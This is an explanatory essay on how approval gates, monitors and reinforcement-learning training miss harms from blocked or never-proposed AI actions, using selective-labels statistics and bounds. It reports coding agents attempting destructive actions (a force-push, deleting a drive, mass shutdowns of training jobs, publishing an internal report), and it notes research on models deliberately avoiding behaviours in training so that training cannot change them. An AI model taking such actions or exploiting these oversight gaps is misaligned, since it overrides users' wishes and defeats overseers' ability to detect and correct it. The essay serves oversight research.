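# Learning about harms from actions an AI system never takes

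## What goes unseen when only an AI system's actual actions are judged?

People who oversee an AI system learn about it mainly from what it does. According to *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), overseers audit models before deployment, monitor them during use and investigate incidents afterwards. All of this depends on observable behaviour. If a person or program stops an action, or the system never proposes it, the harm it would have caused is never recorded. Overseers therefore learn from a selected sample of what the system might do. Statisticians face the same problem in studying bail decisions, lending and medicine.

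Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the permission system of the company's coding agent, an AI system that writes software and runs commands on a computer. In one example, a user asks the agent to help "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel lines of work on a program, and teams keep shared copies of them on a remote server. The agent lists the remote branches, picks those whose names fit a pattern and issues a command to delete them. Suppose the user declines, which is sensible because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. Nobody then learns whether the deletion would have done damage. The branches may all have been stale, or one may have held the only copy of a colleague's work. Anthropic designed an automated check to refuse such commands itself, and when it does, the effect of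 the deletion also remains unknown.

A developer's account on the blog of the software firm Karakun (2026) describes a risky command that did run. After the server rejected an agent's attempt to upload changes, the agent retried with an option that overwrites whatever is on the server. Nothing of value was lost, because the command replaced only the agent's own earlier work. If a reviewer had stopped it, everyone involved would probably have believed the reviewer had prevented a loss.

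### Where the records come from

Developers train current models partly on ratings. The model produces several responses to a prompt, a person or another model scores or ranks them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Developers often fit a reward model to these ratings so that it can score further responses automatically. Where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, the program can supply the score. *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version, in which training compares each response's score with the average for a group of responses to the same prompt. In all these methods, only responses that the model actually produced receive a score.

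An agent often works behind an approval gate, a person or classifier that allows or blocks each proposed action before it runs. In Anthropic's Claude Code, file reads and edits inside the project go unchecked, and a language model classifier allows or blocks most other actions, including shell commands and web requests. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code brings the user back in. Anthropic began making this gate the default for individual and team subscribers in August 2026. It reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approve 97% of the permission prompts they see.

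A monitor is a program that reads a system's activity and flags some of it for review, often after the event. Monitoring after the event doesn't prevent an action or change its outcome, but any action the monitor misses isn't counted. For this reason, when AISI built a monitor to find models cheating in its evaluations, it described the resulting totals as lower bounds.

### Three kinds of action and two unknowns

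An action is *taken* if it ran. It is *blocked* if the system proposed it but a person or program stopped it before it ran. It is *unproposed* if the system could have taken it but did not propose it during the period observed. Blocked and unproposed actions are both *untried*.

When an AI system takes an action, an overseer has the command, the circumstances and usually the result, although some damage surfaces late or escapes notice. When an action is blocked, the overseer has only the command and the circumstances. Blocked actions can still be counted, which gives evidence of what agents attempt. *Permission Denied* (2026) ran coding agents in environments with tightened security settings and found at least one blocked operation in 675 of 2,051 trials under a strict policy. Raw totals can mislead because they include repeated attempts. Trials that ran into the ban on outbound connections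 averaged 10.5 denials each, against 1.4 for trials that ran into limits on privileges, mostly because agents tried again. These counts don't measure the damage that would have followed, and many of the blocked operations may have been harmless.

The overseer has no direct evidence about an action the system has never proposed. The system might never take it, might take it only in a situation that has not come up yet, or might take it once in a hundred thousand sessions, more than anyone has watched. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recalled an agent that asked to delete the computer's C drive, even though it was working in a confined environment. Before that request, the deletion was one of countless actions the agent had not proposed.

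These gaps involve two unknowns. The first is whether the system would ever take an action, and if so, when and how often. The second is how much harm the action would cause. A blocked action largely settles whether the system would act, at least in that setting, but not how much harm would have followed. The reverse can be true of an action the system has never proposed. Erasing a company's production database is clearly harmful, for example, but it may be uncertain whether the agent would do it. Expected harm is the likelihood of the action multiplied by the harm it would cause, so a good estimate of one is of little use if the other is a wild guess.

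The text of a command often doesn't show how harmful it is. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, give the example of a routine instruction to clear out old build files and recompile a program. The instruction runs a script stored in the project, so exactly the same command can delete only files that the computer can regenerate in one project, but delete the source code and its history in another.

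Reports of averted disasters deserve the same caution. Anthropic says its gate blocked, among other internal actions, a mass shutdown with deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress on hundreds of GPUs. There is strong reason to think the damage would have been serious, since the jobs were running. In another case, the agent tried to publish an internal report on a public code-sharing site after an upload failed. The harm would have depended on what the report contained and whether any outsider found it in time, and blocking the action removed the chance to find out.

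The selection of actions is also far from random. Of the 107 software practitioners who answered the permission questions in the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 98.1% were more comfortable granting read-only access, while 69.2% were less likely to allow an agent to delete files and 23.4% said they would never allow it. If people behave as they answered, there will be many outcomes to learn from for actions that can hardly hurt anyone, but few for actions that can. But people may well be more lenient than they think, given how many permission prompts users approve.

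### The selective labels problem

A little notation makes the gap exact. For each proposed action, let D = 1 if it runs and D = 0 if the gate blocks it. Let Y(1) be the outcome if the action runs and Y(0) the outcome if it does not, with 1 standing for damage and 0 for none. Statisticians call these potential outcomes. Every proposal has both, but the world only ever reveals one of them: Y(1) is visible when D = 1 and at no other time. The overall rate at which proposed actions would do damage is then

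P(Y(1) = 1) = P(Y(1) = 1 | D = 1) × P(D = 1) + P(Y(1) = 1 | D = 0) × P(D = 0).

The records supply every term on the right except P(Y(1) = 1 | D = 0), the rate at which the blocked actions would have done damage. Suppose an agent proposes 100 deletions, the gate allows 90, and one of those does damage. The true rate is 1% if none of the ten blocked deletions was dangerous and 11% if all of them were. An overseer who reports one in ninety as the risk of letting this agent delete things assumes that the blocked deletions resembled the allowed ones, even though the gate is meant to block the dangerous ones.

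Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) named this difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*. Data have selective labels when an earlier decision determines whether anyone observes the outcome of a case. In their leading example, bail, the court learns whether a defendant returns for the hearing only if a judge releases the defendant before trial. Developers can therefore train and test a tool that predicts failure to appear only on defendants whom judges released. Judges also notice things that the file omits, so two defendants with identical files may differ in risk, and that difference may be why a judge released one and detained the other. Lakkaraju and colleagues' remedy uses the differences between lenient and strict judges. The problem matters in practice because more than 60% of the US population lives in places where courts use risk assessment tools, according to *Bridging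 Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025).

Lending has the same problem, since a lender sees repayment only on loans it makes. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls working for a small-loans company that wanted to compare a machine-learning system with its human loan officers. The comparison was easy where the system was stricter, because the officers had made the loan and the repayment record showed who was right. But where the officers had refused a loan the system would have made, there was no repayment record to check. Approval gates have the same asymmetry, in that a company can use existing records to work out what a stricter gate would have prevented, but not what a looser one would let through.

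D'Amour, who codes the decisions the other way round (0 for a granted loan), also points out two assumptions in the notation. The outcome must depend only on the decision, not on how anyone reached it, and the decision in one case must not affect the outcomes of other cases. The second assumption is doubtful for agents because, for example, deleting a branch changes what later commands do. Also, unlike a loan case, an agent's task continues after a refusal. The agent tries something else, and Y(0) includes any damage from that.

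In medical testing, the decision is whether to test a patient. *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2024) studied 54,746 women aged 45 or under in a British health database. About half had a mammogram over ten years, and 3% of those were diagnosed with breast cancer in that time, compared with about 2% for the whole group, a rate taken from published statistics. The tested women were at higher risk, as they should be if doctors test sensibly, so a model that treated them as typical would overstate the risk for everyone else. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) notes that medical statisticians have studied a closely related problem, verification bias, since at least the 1980s. An untested patient either has the disease or does not, and a later test may still find it, but when an AI system's command is blocked,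 the damage never happens.

Wang and colleagues explicitly connect this problem to AI agents. They point out that when a gate learns from the outcomes of the actions it allows, it selects its own training data. In the worst case, the gate gives an action a poor score and blocks it, so there is never an outcome to correct the score. Their gate screens actions for usefulness rather than safety, but an overcautious safety gate would have the same problem. Recorded features of the cases can make up for the missing outcomes only if two conditions hold. Nothing unrecorded can affect both the decision and the outcome (the data are then missing at random), and every kind of case must have some chance of being allowed (overlap).

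The bail analogy is a poor fit for actions an agent never proposes. Defendants come before the judge regardless of the judge's habits, but an agent itself determines which actions reach the gate. The closest equivalent in lending is a person who never applies for a loan. Even a complete solution to the selective labels problem would recover outcomes only for the actions the gate blocked.

### Harm as a comparison

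So far "damage" has meant a bad outcome, which is slightly too simple. On the most widely accepted definition, an action harms someone if that person would have been better off without it. Judging harm therefore means comparing two potential outcomes, only one of which anyone sees. This makes harm hard to establish even for actions the system did take. If a server fails after an agent changes its settings, the change did harm only if the server would otherwise have stayed up.

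Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, use a medical example to show that equal survival rates can hide a difference in harm. Half of all patients with a certain disease die if left untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom recover on their own, so 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%, so 80% survive again. Everyone who dies after treatment 1 would have died without it, but treatment 2 kills some people who would have lived. In their model, these people make up 10% of all patients, because the treatment kills 20% and half of those would have recovered untreated.

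The harm of an action can be measured as the expected loss compared with a default action, counting only the cases that come out worse. If Y marks damage, with Y(1) the outcome under the action and Y(0) the outcome under the default, harm is the average of max(0, Y(1) − Y(0)). Benefit reverses the subtraction, and the net effect is benefit minus harm. In an example with two treatments, both raise survival by 30 percentage points over no treatment. Treatment 1 has a benefit of 30 and a harm of zero, while treatment 2 has a benefit of 40 and a harm of 10. A randomised trial would establish the net effect of 30 but, without further assumptions about how the treatments work, could not separate it into benefit and harm, because no patient is both treated and untreated.

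Whether an action counts as harmful also depends on the default it is compared with. A medicine might be compared with a placebo, and a doctor's error with standard practice. For a coding agent, the default could be doing nothing, asking the user first, or doing what a careful engineer would have done, and the choice can change whether the same action counts as harmful. Philosophers have proposed rival definitions of harm because the comparison seems to give the wrong answer in some cases. For example, if a second agent would have deleted the same branch a minute later, the first deletion counts as harmless under the simple comparison. Richens and colleagues argue that a more careful causal analysis can handle such cases while still relying on the comparison.

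## When can observed outcomes stand in for missing ones?

The outcomes of allowed actions are good evidence about blocked ones if the gate's reasons for blocking had nothing to do with danger, or if those reasons are all on record. Otherwise, the outcomes can mislead. Statisticians distinguish three kinds of missing data by why they are missing. In the formulas below, X stands for everything on record about a proposed action, such as the command, the user's request and the project. As before, D = 1 means the gate let the action run. Y is short for Y(1), so Y = 1 means the action would do damage if it ran.

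### Three kinds of missing outcome

Outcomes are *missing completely at random* when the chance of observing one is the same for every case:

P(D = 1 | X, Y) = P(D = 1).

Suppose a company stops one proposal in a hundred at random to see how its agent responds to refusals. The stopped proposals are then a random sample of all proposals, so the damage rate among those that ran is a good estimate of the overall rate.

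Outcomes are *missing at random* when the chance of observing one depends only on recorded features:

P(D = 1 | X, Y) = P(D = 1 | X).

Suppose a gate allows every file read but only a randomly chosen half of file deletions, because its reviewers are short of time. If deletions are riskier than reads, the damage rate among the actions that ran will be lower than the rate for all proposed actions, because too few deletions ran. But since the deletions were chosen at random, those that ran resemble those that did not. An analyst can therefore calculate a damage rate for each type of command and average the rates, weighting each by how often the agent proposed that type. According to *Missing data and bias in physics education research* (2018), researchers often confuse "missing at random" with "missing completely at random" and wrongly conclude that any systematic pattern in the gaps rules out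 a correction.

Outcomes are *missing not at random* when the chance of observing one still depends on the outcome after taking account of everything recorded:

P(D = 1 | X, Y) ≠ P(D = 1 | X).

Suppose a reviewer is asked to approve the deletion of two old branches and remembers that a colleague keeps unfinished work on one of them. The reviewer refuses that deletion and allows the other. The log entries for the two deletions look alike, so no calculation based on the log can reveal that the refused one was dangerous.

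Chatbot ratings have a similar problem. Users rate only a small share of conversations, and *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) observes that dissatisfied users are more likely to leave a rating. Suppose 900 of 1,000 conversations satisfy the user, and that 2% of satisfied users and 10% of dissatisfied ones leave a rating. The developer receives 18 good ratings and 10 bad ones, so satisfaction appears to be 64% when it is 90%. The paper's correction groups conversations by topic and assumes that, within a topic, users are equally likely to rate good and bad conversations. This works if the bias arises only because users rate more often in topics where the chatbot does badly. But dissatisfied users probably also rate more often within each topic, in which case some of the bias remains.

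The statistician Donald Rubin defined "missing at random" in 1976. *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) found that later writers used the term in two senses. Rubin's definition concerns only the pattern of gaps that occurred, but most later authors require the condition to hold for every pattern that could have occurred. If a gate blocks nothing for a week, that week's data are missing at random in Rubin's sense because there are no gaps. They may not be in the broader sense, because the gate might have blocked something for an unrecorded reason. To predict how the gate will behave next week, an overseer needs the broader sense.

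If outcomes are missing completely at random, allowed and blocked actions should have similar recorded features, so records can provide evidence against this assumption. *A Novel Test of Missing Completely at Random* (2023) proposes one way to check. But overseers can't tell from records whether outcomes are missing at random or not at random, because that would require the missing outcomes. They have to argue for one or the other from what they know about how the gate selects actions to block. The economist Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, thinks the assumption that outcomes are missing at random is rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment, in which chance alone determines who gets which treatment.

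### What a model learns from allowed actions

An overseer might train a model on the outcomes of allowed actions and then use it to predict damage for every proposal. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) point out in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that such a model estimates P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the damage rate among actions of a given description that the gate allowed. The overseer wants P(Y = 1 | X), the damage rate among all proposed actions of that description, including the blocked ones. The two rates are equal if the gate never blocks actions of that description, or if the blocked ones would have done damage as often as the allowed ones. If outcomes are missing at random, the second condition holds for every description that includes both blocked and allowed actions.

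Suppose an agent proposes 100 database deletions that look identical in the log. Eighty would delete test copies and twenty would delete live databases. A reviewer who knows which is which allows only the eighty, and none of those does any damage. A model trained on these outcomes learns that database deletions are safe, although one in five of the proposed deletions would have destroyed a live database.

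Hidden information can also reverse a model's ranking of cases, so that it scores the dangerous ones as safest. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* examined this in heart-attack prediction. Doctors can confirm a blocked coronary artery only by threading a catheter to the heart, an invasive test. They decide whom to test partly from the electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and partly from symptoms and blood tests. The study's models were given only the ECG.

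The researchers used records from the emergency department of an urban teaching hospital. They trained three models on 2,437 visits that led to catheterisation, to predict whether the patient would receive a stent or bypass within ten days. They then applied the models to 65,854 visits with neither catheterisation nor a stress test. Since no one knew the state of these patients' arteries, the researchers checked the predictions against deaths and other major cardiac events over the next 30 days. They measured accuracy as the probability that a model ranks a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Accuracy was 0.740 to 0.770 among catheterised patients but 0.381 to 0.478 among untested patients, so untested patients with higher predicted risk tended to have fewer cardiac events.

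The researchers' explanation starts with patients whose ECG looks normal. Doctors send these patients for catheterisation only if something else worries them, such as severe symptoms or an abnormal blood test. A normal ECG can therefore go with serious disease among tested patients. A model given only the ECG learns to treat normal recordings as a warning, even though they are rightly reassuring in untested patients.

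In a second experiment, the researchers trained models on ECGs from a hospital in Chongqing, China. All 18,909 patients in that dataset had undergone the invasive test. A model trained to recognise a type of heart attack that usually shows on the ECG scored 0.709 among the untested emergency patients. A model trained on unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, scored 0.310. Among the 10% of patients the angina model rated lowest, 34.3% had a major cardiac event within 30 days, compared with 5.7% among the 10% it rated highest.

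Testing decisions probably don't explain all of this. The angina model also ranked catheterised patients the wrong way round for 30-day events, scoring 0.402. Unstable angina by definition involves no detectable damage to the heart muscle, and the comparison patients in Chongqing included people with heart attacks, so the model may have partly learned to recognise the absence of a heart attack. The first experiment also used different outcome measures for tested and untested patients.

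A simulation avoids these complications because the researchers set its rules. They made 70% of disease cases undetectable from the ECG and let a hidden clinical sign influence who was tested. A model trained on the simulated tested patients scored 0.378 among the untested. The researchers then tried a form of inverse propensity weighting, which gives more weight to observed cases that were unlikely to be observed. The score stayed at 0.378 when the weights were based on the ECG alone, but rose to 0.638 when they were based on the true chance of testing, which took the hidden sign into account. The ranking reversed only when both testing was selective and many cases were undetectable.

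Selection at an approval gate works in the opposite direction from medical testing, because doctors test patients they think are ill, while reviewers allow actions they think are safe. A reviewer may allow an alarming command only after learning something reassuring about it, but allow ordinary commands with little scrutiny. Among allowed actions, alarming commands could then do less damage than ordinary ones, and a model trained on the outcomes would rate alarming commands as safer. If the model replaced the reviewer, it would allow alarming commands without the reassuring information.

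### When some actions never get through

Weighting could work in the simulation because every kind of patient had some chance of being tested. This condition is overlap:

P(D = 1 | X = x) > 0 for every description x that occurs among the proposals.

If a gate allows one in fifty actions of some kind, each one that runs can be weighted to stand in for fifty. If it allows one in a thousand, a single outcome stands in for a thousand, and the estimate becomes very unstable. If it allows none, there is no outcome to weight. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) describes the weights in this case as infinite. A predictive model can still produce an estimate by extrapolating from actions the gate did allow, but the records contain no outcomes to check it against.

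De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that this failure is typical of selective labels. Standard corrections for biased samples assume that every case had some chance of being observed. But judges, doctors and reviewers try to predict the same outcome that their decisions may hide, so the cases they most confidently judge dangerous never produce an observed outcome. The paper's example is New Hampshire, where defendants arrested for murder, among other charges, may be ineligible for release before trial. Even if the court file contained everything the judge knew, it would hold no evidence about what such defendants do when released.

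They propose trusting the experts where the experts agree. They train a second model to predict the human decision, which is always on record. Where that model gives a case almost no chance of being let through, they treat the experts' prediction as the observed outcome. They tested this on calls to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers choose which reports to investigate. On the real data, the method made little difference to overall accuracy, probably because only a few of the screened-out calls had such predictable decisions. They also altered the data so that workers correctly screened out whole classes of calls. A model trained only on observed outcomes then did badly on those calls, and tests on the observed cases alone did not reveal the problem.

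With this remedy, the overseer of an AI gate records as harmful every action that the gate always blocks, so the data can never show that the gate is too strict. That may be reasonable for a command that erases a production database, which hardly anyone needs to see run, but it is much less reasonable for outbound connections, because a blanket ban on them may stop many harmless actions.

Automated gates show the trade-off between the two conditions clearly. Suppose a classifier reads only the user's messages and the proposed command, and the log keeps both. Nothing outside the log can have influenced its decision, so outcomes are missing at random. But if the classifier always gives the same answer to the same input, every input is either always allowed or always blocked, and there is no overlap. An analyst could describe actions more broadly, for example as "deletions of a remote branch",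 so that each category includes some allowed and some blocked actions. But this leaves out the details the classifier used to judge danger, and they become hidden factors. *A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025) makes the general point that recording more features reduces the risk of hidden factors but makes overlap harder to achieve. Human reviewers have the opposite weakness. They are inconsistent enough to allow an action one day and refuse a similar one the next, which creates overlap, but they know things that the log omits.

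### Bounds without assumptions

An overseer who cannot defend either condition can still use the records to rule out some answers. In Manski's approach, *partial identification*, the analyst reports the full range of answers consistent with the data and with any assumptions they are willing to defend. If the analyst assumes nothing about the missing outcomes, the ends of this range are the *worst-case bounds*.

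Take an invented gate that sees 10,000 proposed actions, allows 9,700 and blocks 300. Of the actions it allows, 97 prove harmful, which is 1%. The blocked actions might all have been harmless, or all harmful, so the total number of harmful proposals lies between 97 and 397. The harm rate of all proposals is therefore between 0.97% and 3.97%. In general,

P(Y = 1 | D = 1) × P(D = 1) ≤ P(Y = 1) ≤ P(Y = 1 | D = 1) × P(D = 1) + P(D = 0).

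The width of the range equals the share of actions blocked, here three percentage points.

The gate's recall, the share of harmful actions that it blocks, is much less certain. If none of the blocked actions was harmful, recall is zero. If all of them were, it is 300 out of 397, or 76%. The table gives some cases in between.

| Share of blocked actions that were harmful | Harmful actions blocked | Harm rate of all proposals | Recall |
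|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0.97% | 0% |
| 1% | 3 | 1.00% | 3% |
| 10% | 30 | 1.27% | 24% |
| 50% | 150 | 2.47% | 61% |
| 100% | 300 | 3.97% | 76% |

If the blocked actions were just as harmful as the allowed ones, the gate caught 3% of harmful actions by blocking 3% of all actions, which is no better than blocking at random. Even if all 300 blocked actions were harmful, the gate missed 24% of harmful actions because it let 97 through, so its recall was at most 76%. These figures assume that someone noticed every harmful action that ran.

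A larger sample with the same proportions, even one of 100,000 proposals, would not narrow the bounds, because the same share of outcomes would be missing. In 1949, the econometrician Tjalling Koopmans distinguished errors that shrink as data accumulate from gaps that would remain even with unlimited data of the same kind.

The bounds also become less useful when harm varies in severity. For outcomes on a scale from 1 to M, the width of the range for the average is (M − 1) times the share of outcomes missing, according to *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026). If an action could cost between $0 and $1 million, blocking 3% of proposals leaves the average loss per proposal uncertain by $30,000. If the cost of an action has no limit, the average has no upper bound. This is a serious weakness for AI safety, where people worry most about rare actions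 with enormous consequences.

*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) recounts that William Cochran considered worst-case bounds for surveys with missing answers in the 1950s but dropped them because they were so wide. Manski revived the idea in 1989. He argues that a wide range accurately describes what the data can show, and that a precise figure resting on an indefensible assumption is worse. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) adds that researchers had long assumed data were useful only if they gave an exact answer, when data that can't do so may still rule out many possible answers. In the example of the invented gate, the data rule out any miss rate below 24%.

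The 10,000 cases include only actions the agent proposed, so the bounds would be the same whether or not the agent would wipe a database in some situation that has not yet arisen. A new version of the agent, or the same agent given different work, might propose different actions, and the old bounds would not apply to them.

### Narrowing the bounds

Most overseers would be willing to assume something about the blocked actions. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, offer a way to state such assumptions precisely. For actions of description x, let δ(x) be the harm rate among the blocked ones minus the harm rate among the allowed ones. It measures how far hidden factors have separated the two groups. The harm rate of all proposed actions of that description is then

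P(Y = 1 | X = x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x, D = 1) + P(D = 0 | X = x) × δ(x).

The only unknown on the right is δ(x). Setting it to zero means assuming there are no hidden factors. Letting it take any value that keeps the blocked rate between 0% and 100% gives Manski's worst-case bounds. The analyst can also choose limits in between, for example by assuming that blocked actions are between 1 and Γ times as harmful as allowed actions of the same description.

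If the invented gate's log contained no useful features and Γ were 10, the harm rate among blocked actions would be between 1% and 10%. The second and third rows of the table would then be the limits, so the overall harm rate would be between 1.00% and 1.27%, and recall would be between 3% and 24%.

Now suppose the log records the type of command. Of the 10,000 proposals, 1,000 are deletions. The gate allows 800 of these, 40 of which do harm (5%), and blocks 200. Of the other 9,000 proposals, it allows 8,900, 57 of which do harm (0.64%), and blocks 100. With Γ still at 10, the harm rate is 5% to 50% among blocked deletions and 0.64% to 6.4% among other blocked actions. That makes about 11 to 106 harmful actions blocked, and recall of 10% to 52%. The range has moved up because most of the blocked actions were deletions, and allowed deletions did harm more often than other allowed commands.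 The assumption now compares blocked deletions with allowed deletions, which is easier to defend than comparing them with everything the gate allowed.

We can also use the method in reverse, to find the assumption a claim needs. Suppose the company says that its gate stops at least half of all harmful actions. Since 97 got through, the gate must have blocked at least 97 for the claim to hold, which requires Γ to be about 9. Experts could then examine a sample of blocked deletions and judge whether they really were nine times as likely to be harmful as allowed ones, so that nearly half would have done damage. Rambachan and colleagues call the point at which a conclusion fails its "breakdown" level. In loan data from an Australian bank, one of their comparisons between income groups held unless rejected and other unfunded applicants were at least 1.69 times as likely to default as similar borrowers.

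A value of the ratio Γ that seems cautious in lending may be far too small for a safety gate. The better a gate is at spotting danger that the log doesn't capture, the larger Γ must be, so a company cannot claim that its reviewers have excellent judgement and also assume that Γ is close to 1. The company cannot determine the right value from its records. Manski calls the general problem the "Law of Decreasing Credibility", meaning that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger.

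Rambachan and colleagues' method also requires overlap. If the gate blocks every action of some kind, there is no allowed rate to multiply by Γ. Khan and colleagues split the estimate in two for such cases. They calculate the part with observed outcomes as usual, and bound the rest by assuming that average outcomes change only gradually between similar cases. Suppose an allowed kind of action does harm 5% of the time, and the analyst assumes that the rate for a closely similar blocked kind differs by at most ten percentage points. The blocked kind's rate is then between 0% and 15%. The range is wider when the two kinds are less similar.

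Using observed outcomes in place of missing ones depends on a sensible measure of similarity, which is hard to find for an agent's commands. In the example from Wu, Chen and colleagues, the same instruction to clear out old build files was harmless in one project and destroyed the source code in another. Because the wording was identical, a useful measure would have to include the files and scripts that a command touches, and the gate's log may not contain them.

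## What does safety training fail to learn about untried actions?

An approval gate hides the outcomes of the actions it blocks. Training has an earlier gap, because developers can reward or penalise only what the model produces during training. If the model never takes a certain dangerous action in that time, developers never penalise that action directly and have to rely on the model to generalise from the actions they did score.

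### From ratings to a changed model

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard procedure. Developers first train a model to imitate example answers. They then sample two answers to each prompt from this starting model, and a person picks the better one. Next, they fit a reward model R so that differences in its scores match people's choices:

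P(a person prefers a₁ to a₀) = σ(R(s, a₁) − R(s, a₀)).

Here s is the prompt, a₁ and a₀ are the two answers, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. The formula predicts an even split when the scores are equal, and predicts that people will choose the higher-scoring answer 88% of the time when it leads by two points.

In the last step, the model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. In the basic version, people don't rate these new answers. A penalty limits how far the model moves from the starting model.

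The model's *policy*, written π(a | s), is the probability it gives to each action a in situation s. For a chatbot, the action is a whole answer. Training moves the model's parameters in the direction of the *policy gradient*:

∇J = average, over actions a drawn from π, of A(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s).

A(s, a) is the action's *advantage*, its score minus the average score of the model's actions in the same situation. The second factor, ∇ log π(a | s), is the direction of change that would raise the action's probability fastest. A positive advantage makes the action more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Since nobody can average over every possible answer, developers estimate the gradient from N samples:

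∇J ≈ (1/N) × [A(s₁, a₁) × ∇ log π(a₁ | s₁) + … + A(s_N, a_N) × ∇ log π(a_N | s_N)].

An action that was not sampled has no term in this sum, so it adds nothing to the update, however harmful it would have been. The same is true when a program that checks answers replaces the reward model.

Even sampled actions sometimes provide no training signal. Wang and colleagues point out that, in the common method that compares each response with others to the same prompt, a group of responses with equal scores gives no gradient because every response's advantage over the others is zero. If a model gives eight equally safe responses to a prompt, the safety score doesn't change the model, even though the model may still have a small chance of responding dangerously to that prompt.

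### A behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 tasks

Suppose a coding agent deletes a user's backups in one task out of 100,000, independently each time. The chance that this never happens in 100,000 training samples is

(1 − 1/100,000)^100,000 ≈ 1/e ≈ 37%.

If an agent has a 1 in 100,000 chance of making a deletion each time it is used, and training leaves that chance unchanged, about 10,000 deletions can be expected over a billion uses. Developers would need about 300,000 samples for a 95% chance of seeing one. Research runs are often much smaller. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained a small model on mathematics problems with 100 updates of 256 answers each, or 25,600 answers. A run of that size would have a 77% chance of never producing a behaviour this rare.

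Even if the model deletes backups once during training, that may not teach it much. With 256 answers per update, 100,000 samples make about 390 updates. A single deletion would directly affect only one of them, and only if the person or program scoring the task detected the missing backups.

Training also reduces a behaviour more slowly as the behaviour becomes rarer, because the policy gradient weights each action by its probability. In the simplest case, the model has a separate adjustable number for each action, and one action scores a point below all the others. Halving that action's probability from 1 in 100,000 then takes about 100 times as much training as halving it from 1 in 1,000. Training can therefore make a common fault rare quickly but take a very long time to remove the rest. A penalty 100 times as large would offset this slowdown on average, but in any one run it has no effect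 unless the model tries the action.

Developers can make a harmful action more likely to appear during training by choosing prompts that are likely to provoke it. If the agent deletes backups in one out of 1,000 tasks that involve a full disk, 100,000 such tasks should produce about 100 deletions. But to choose those tasks, someone has to suspect that full disks matter. If the action depends on a situation that none of the training prompts includes, taking more samples from those prompts won't reveal it.

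Training can make an action more or less likely without ever sampling it, because the same parameters produce all of a model's behaviour. A model that learns not to delete one customer's database will probably be less likely to delete another's. Safety training would be nearly useless without this generalisation, since no developer can sample every harmful act.

Training can also improve the behaviour it samples while performance collapses elsewhere. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) describes a model built to switch between two policies. When the researchers rewarded correct answers on one set of questions, accuracy rose on that set and fell to 0% on a second set with the same underlying questions. The researchers think training made the model choose one policy everywhere but left its underlying ability intact. They designed the model to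 be vulnerable in this way, so the result doesn't indicate how often ordinary training has such effects.

These calculations assume that the model's behaviour in training is a fair sample of what it would do. But in *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) showed with specially prepared models that a model can deliberately avoid some behaviours during training and so keep training from changing them.

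### Scoring answers that nobody has rated

A reward model will score any text, and when the text is unlike anything people rated, it extrapolates from the ratings it has. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical account of the method, explains that a good fit to the ratings offers little protection against errors in these scores, because the reward model learns from one distribution of answers and training a language model against it then changes that distribution. The trained language model may often write answers that were rare or absent among those people rated.

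Ackermann and colleagues illustrate this with a toy problem in which each action is a point on a plane. The reward model learned from points near the starting policy and ranked pairs of nearby points accurately. As training moved the policy away, the rankings quickly became less accurate, and the true reward rose at first and then fell. They also prove that even unlimited ratings of the starting model's answers may not solve the problem. If the reward model is too simple to match human judgement everywhere, it will end up with the best fit to the starting model's answers, which is generally not the best fit to the later model's.

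The researchers refit the reward model to the old ratings, giving more weight to answers that the current model is more likely to write than the starting model was, a method that resembles inverse propensity weighting. In a summarisation test judged by a separate reward model instead of people, summaries from ordinary training beat the reference summaries 62.9% of the time, and summaries from the corrected method beat them 73.6% of the time. The reweighting may account for only part of the gain. In another run, the win rate rose from 59.6% to 67.5% when the researchers kept the old reward model and changed only the version of the model from which the penalty measured distance. The full method reached 71.7%.

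The weights also varied so much that the researchers had to make them nearly equal. This is the overlap problem again. If the starting model almost never writes a certain kind of answer, the old ratings include almost no examples of it to reweight.

### Why training finds a reward model's mistakes

A reward model's score is the true quality of an answer plus an error. Training favours high-scoring answers, and an answer can score highly because it is good or because it is overrated. As training continues, the easy gains in quality run out, and more of the remaining gains in score come from overrating. Errors that would average out over a random sample of answers therefore don't average out over the answers that training selects.

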